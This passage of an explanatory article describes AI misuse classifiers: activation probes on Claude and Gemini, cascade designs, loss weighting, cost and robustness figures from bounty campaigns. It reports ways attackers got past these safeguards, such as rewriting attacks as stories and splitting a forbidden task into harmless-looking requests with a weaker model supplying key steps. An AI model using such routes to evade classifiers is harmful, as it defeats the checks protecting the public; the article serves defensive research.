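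*Constitutional Classifiers++* trained a better probe, which reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The labels caused a problem in training because they apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same polite introduction, an ordinary loss pushes the probe to give that introduction a probability near 0.5 of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

To avoid this, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, giving $\bar{z}_t$, and weighted the loss towards the places where the probe was most confident of harm:

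$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

A position with a score of 3 has about 3,000 ($e^{8}$) times the weight of one with a score of −5. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the introduction as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. The heavy penalty is appropriate because a single alarm stops the answer.

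The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks when it read every layer, and more when it read fewer layers or when the team left out the averaging or the weighting. It did better than the smaller external classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, a weakness that a refusal rate measured on everyday conversation would not reveal.

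Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's caught more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two external classifiers. The team's explanation is that the probe and the Haiku classifier miss different attacks, since their scores agree less closely than those of the two external classifiers. The team chose the weights for these averages using the test attacks themselves, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

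### How large is a probe?

The team's cost example is a guarded model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A linear probe on every layer has

$$46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 188{,}000$$

weights, about a fortieth of the smallest Pythia classifier. It needs roughly 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

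By its own parameter count, this probe would be the smallest classifier in any of the experiments. But it can't work without the 27-billion-parameter model, and counting that model makes it as large as the largest ShieldGemma guard. The probe's own size is the right number for a developer's budget, because the large model runs anyway, but the size including that model is probably more relevant for predicting robustness. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that large classifiers do well because of what they learned in pretraining, and a probe has access to much of that knowledge.

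The best linear probes did worse than a single retrained layer of the same model, so they do not capture everything the guarded model can contribute to classification. Neither Anthropic team reports training the same probe on guarded models of several sizes, so how fast probes improve as the guarded model grows is unknown.

Developers also have to refit a probe when they change the main model, whereas they can keep an external classifier. Refitting may take little work. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes an activation-based detector that needed only ten pairs of examples for each refit and kept its AUROC within 0.007 of the original after fine-tuning. However, that detector was designed to spot breaches of regulations and was not tested against people trying to fool it.

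### What the team found about size and data volume

In the paper's only comparison of classifier sizes under attack, the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through fewer of the 7,000 attacks than the classifier a third of its size, at the same refusal rate on WildChat. This agrees with the 2025 size trend, and the comparison is one of the few to use human-written jailbreaks and a fixed limit on false alarms. However, the two base models may differ in more than size, and the values appear only in a chart.

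The team trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that more did not help. In the 2025 experiment, fully fine-tuned classifiers kept improving with more data. A probe has far fewer weights to adjust, so it should stop benefiting sooner, and its plateau is weak evidence of how much data the external classifiers need. The team does not report results for external classifiers trained on different amounts of data.

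Constitutional Classifiers++ compares two sources of labels. Labels taken from the generator's instructions trained the probe about as well as graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. Using a large labeller seems to help little when the generator already follows a detailed constitution, at least for a linear probe.

### A similar result at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three Gemini models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. The weighted error in the last column counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

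| Classifier | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Simple averaging probe | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
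| Improved probe | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |

Flash, a more capable model than Flash-Lite, did better in every column. Compared with Flash, Pro mainly raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The prompted models return a verdict without a score, so the team could not set them to the same FPR.

The improved probe scores a prompt by its most suspicious stretch of ten tokens instead of averaging over the whole prompt. This change made it usable on prompts of up to a million tokens, even though it was trained only on short ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave a similar error but cost 22 times as much. A cascade that used Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a slightly lower error, although the margins of error overlap.

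The probe still missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash missed, so a probe can match a large classifier on average and be much weaker against one kind of disguised attack. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### The production system

Anthropic's final design uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the first stage and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second. For escalated exchanges, the system combines both scores:

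$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic. Since $c_1$ is close to zero, the mean compute is about $0.055\,c_2$, compared with $0.43\,c_2$ for the earlier cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction the team reports.

The intervals in the table are 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the counts. They are somewhat too narrow because they treat every query as independent.

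| System | Guarded model in the attack tests | Compute relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
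| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

The intervals overlap too much to rank the four systems by their counts. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. If all four were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the new designs would happen about one time in twenty. The campaigns also differed, because for the last two systems the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers practice questions with the grading criteria. Better-paid and better-informed attackers should have found more vulnerabilities,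 so the new designs may be stronger than the counts suggest, unless the new questions were harder.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary, reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. This figure also overstates the effect of the new design, because the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the rate fell by about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

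According to the summary, the new design also adds roughly 1% to the compute used for traffic on Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% in 2025. The two percentages are for different guarded models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute. The fall to 3.5% of the old design's compute is therefore the better measure of the saving.

A developer can therefore keep the same robustness without a larger external classifier, and spend far less. The experiments don't show that size no longer matters, because the second stage comes from a newer generation of Haiku, the probe uses a model larger than either Haiku, and the team did not try a larger second stage.

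### The classifiers in use in late 2026

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content. The probe's verdict and that of a separate language model together determine whether a request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user, and Anthropic has accepted more false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Claude Opus 5.

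The card gives neither the size of the classifiers nor the amount of training data, but it does describe how Anthropic made the data. Staff collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks they were most worried about, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated attackers. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The process resembles the adversarial training of the Pythia classifiers, but there is no published measurement of how much each round improved robustness.

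External testers had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers did get an exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. An exchange classifier reads one conversation at a time, so a larger one would not necessarily help against a task spread over several. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful information on 2 of 200 questions.

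Automated attackers may be a harder test of classifiers than people are. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated attack system of its own with the bounty hunters who had attacked three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers that year. On eight questions per generation, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. Anthropic has not yet published how much harmful detail these attacks obtained, but people's failure to find a universal jailbreak after many hours of trying now looks like weaker evidence of robustness than it did in January.

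Some failures occur outside the classifier, like the software fault in the first prototype. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, which left about 133 million exchanges unscreened.

The newest release again focuses on reducing false alarms. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (November 2026) that Anthropic claims Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's and block fewer legitimate requests.
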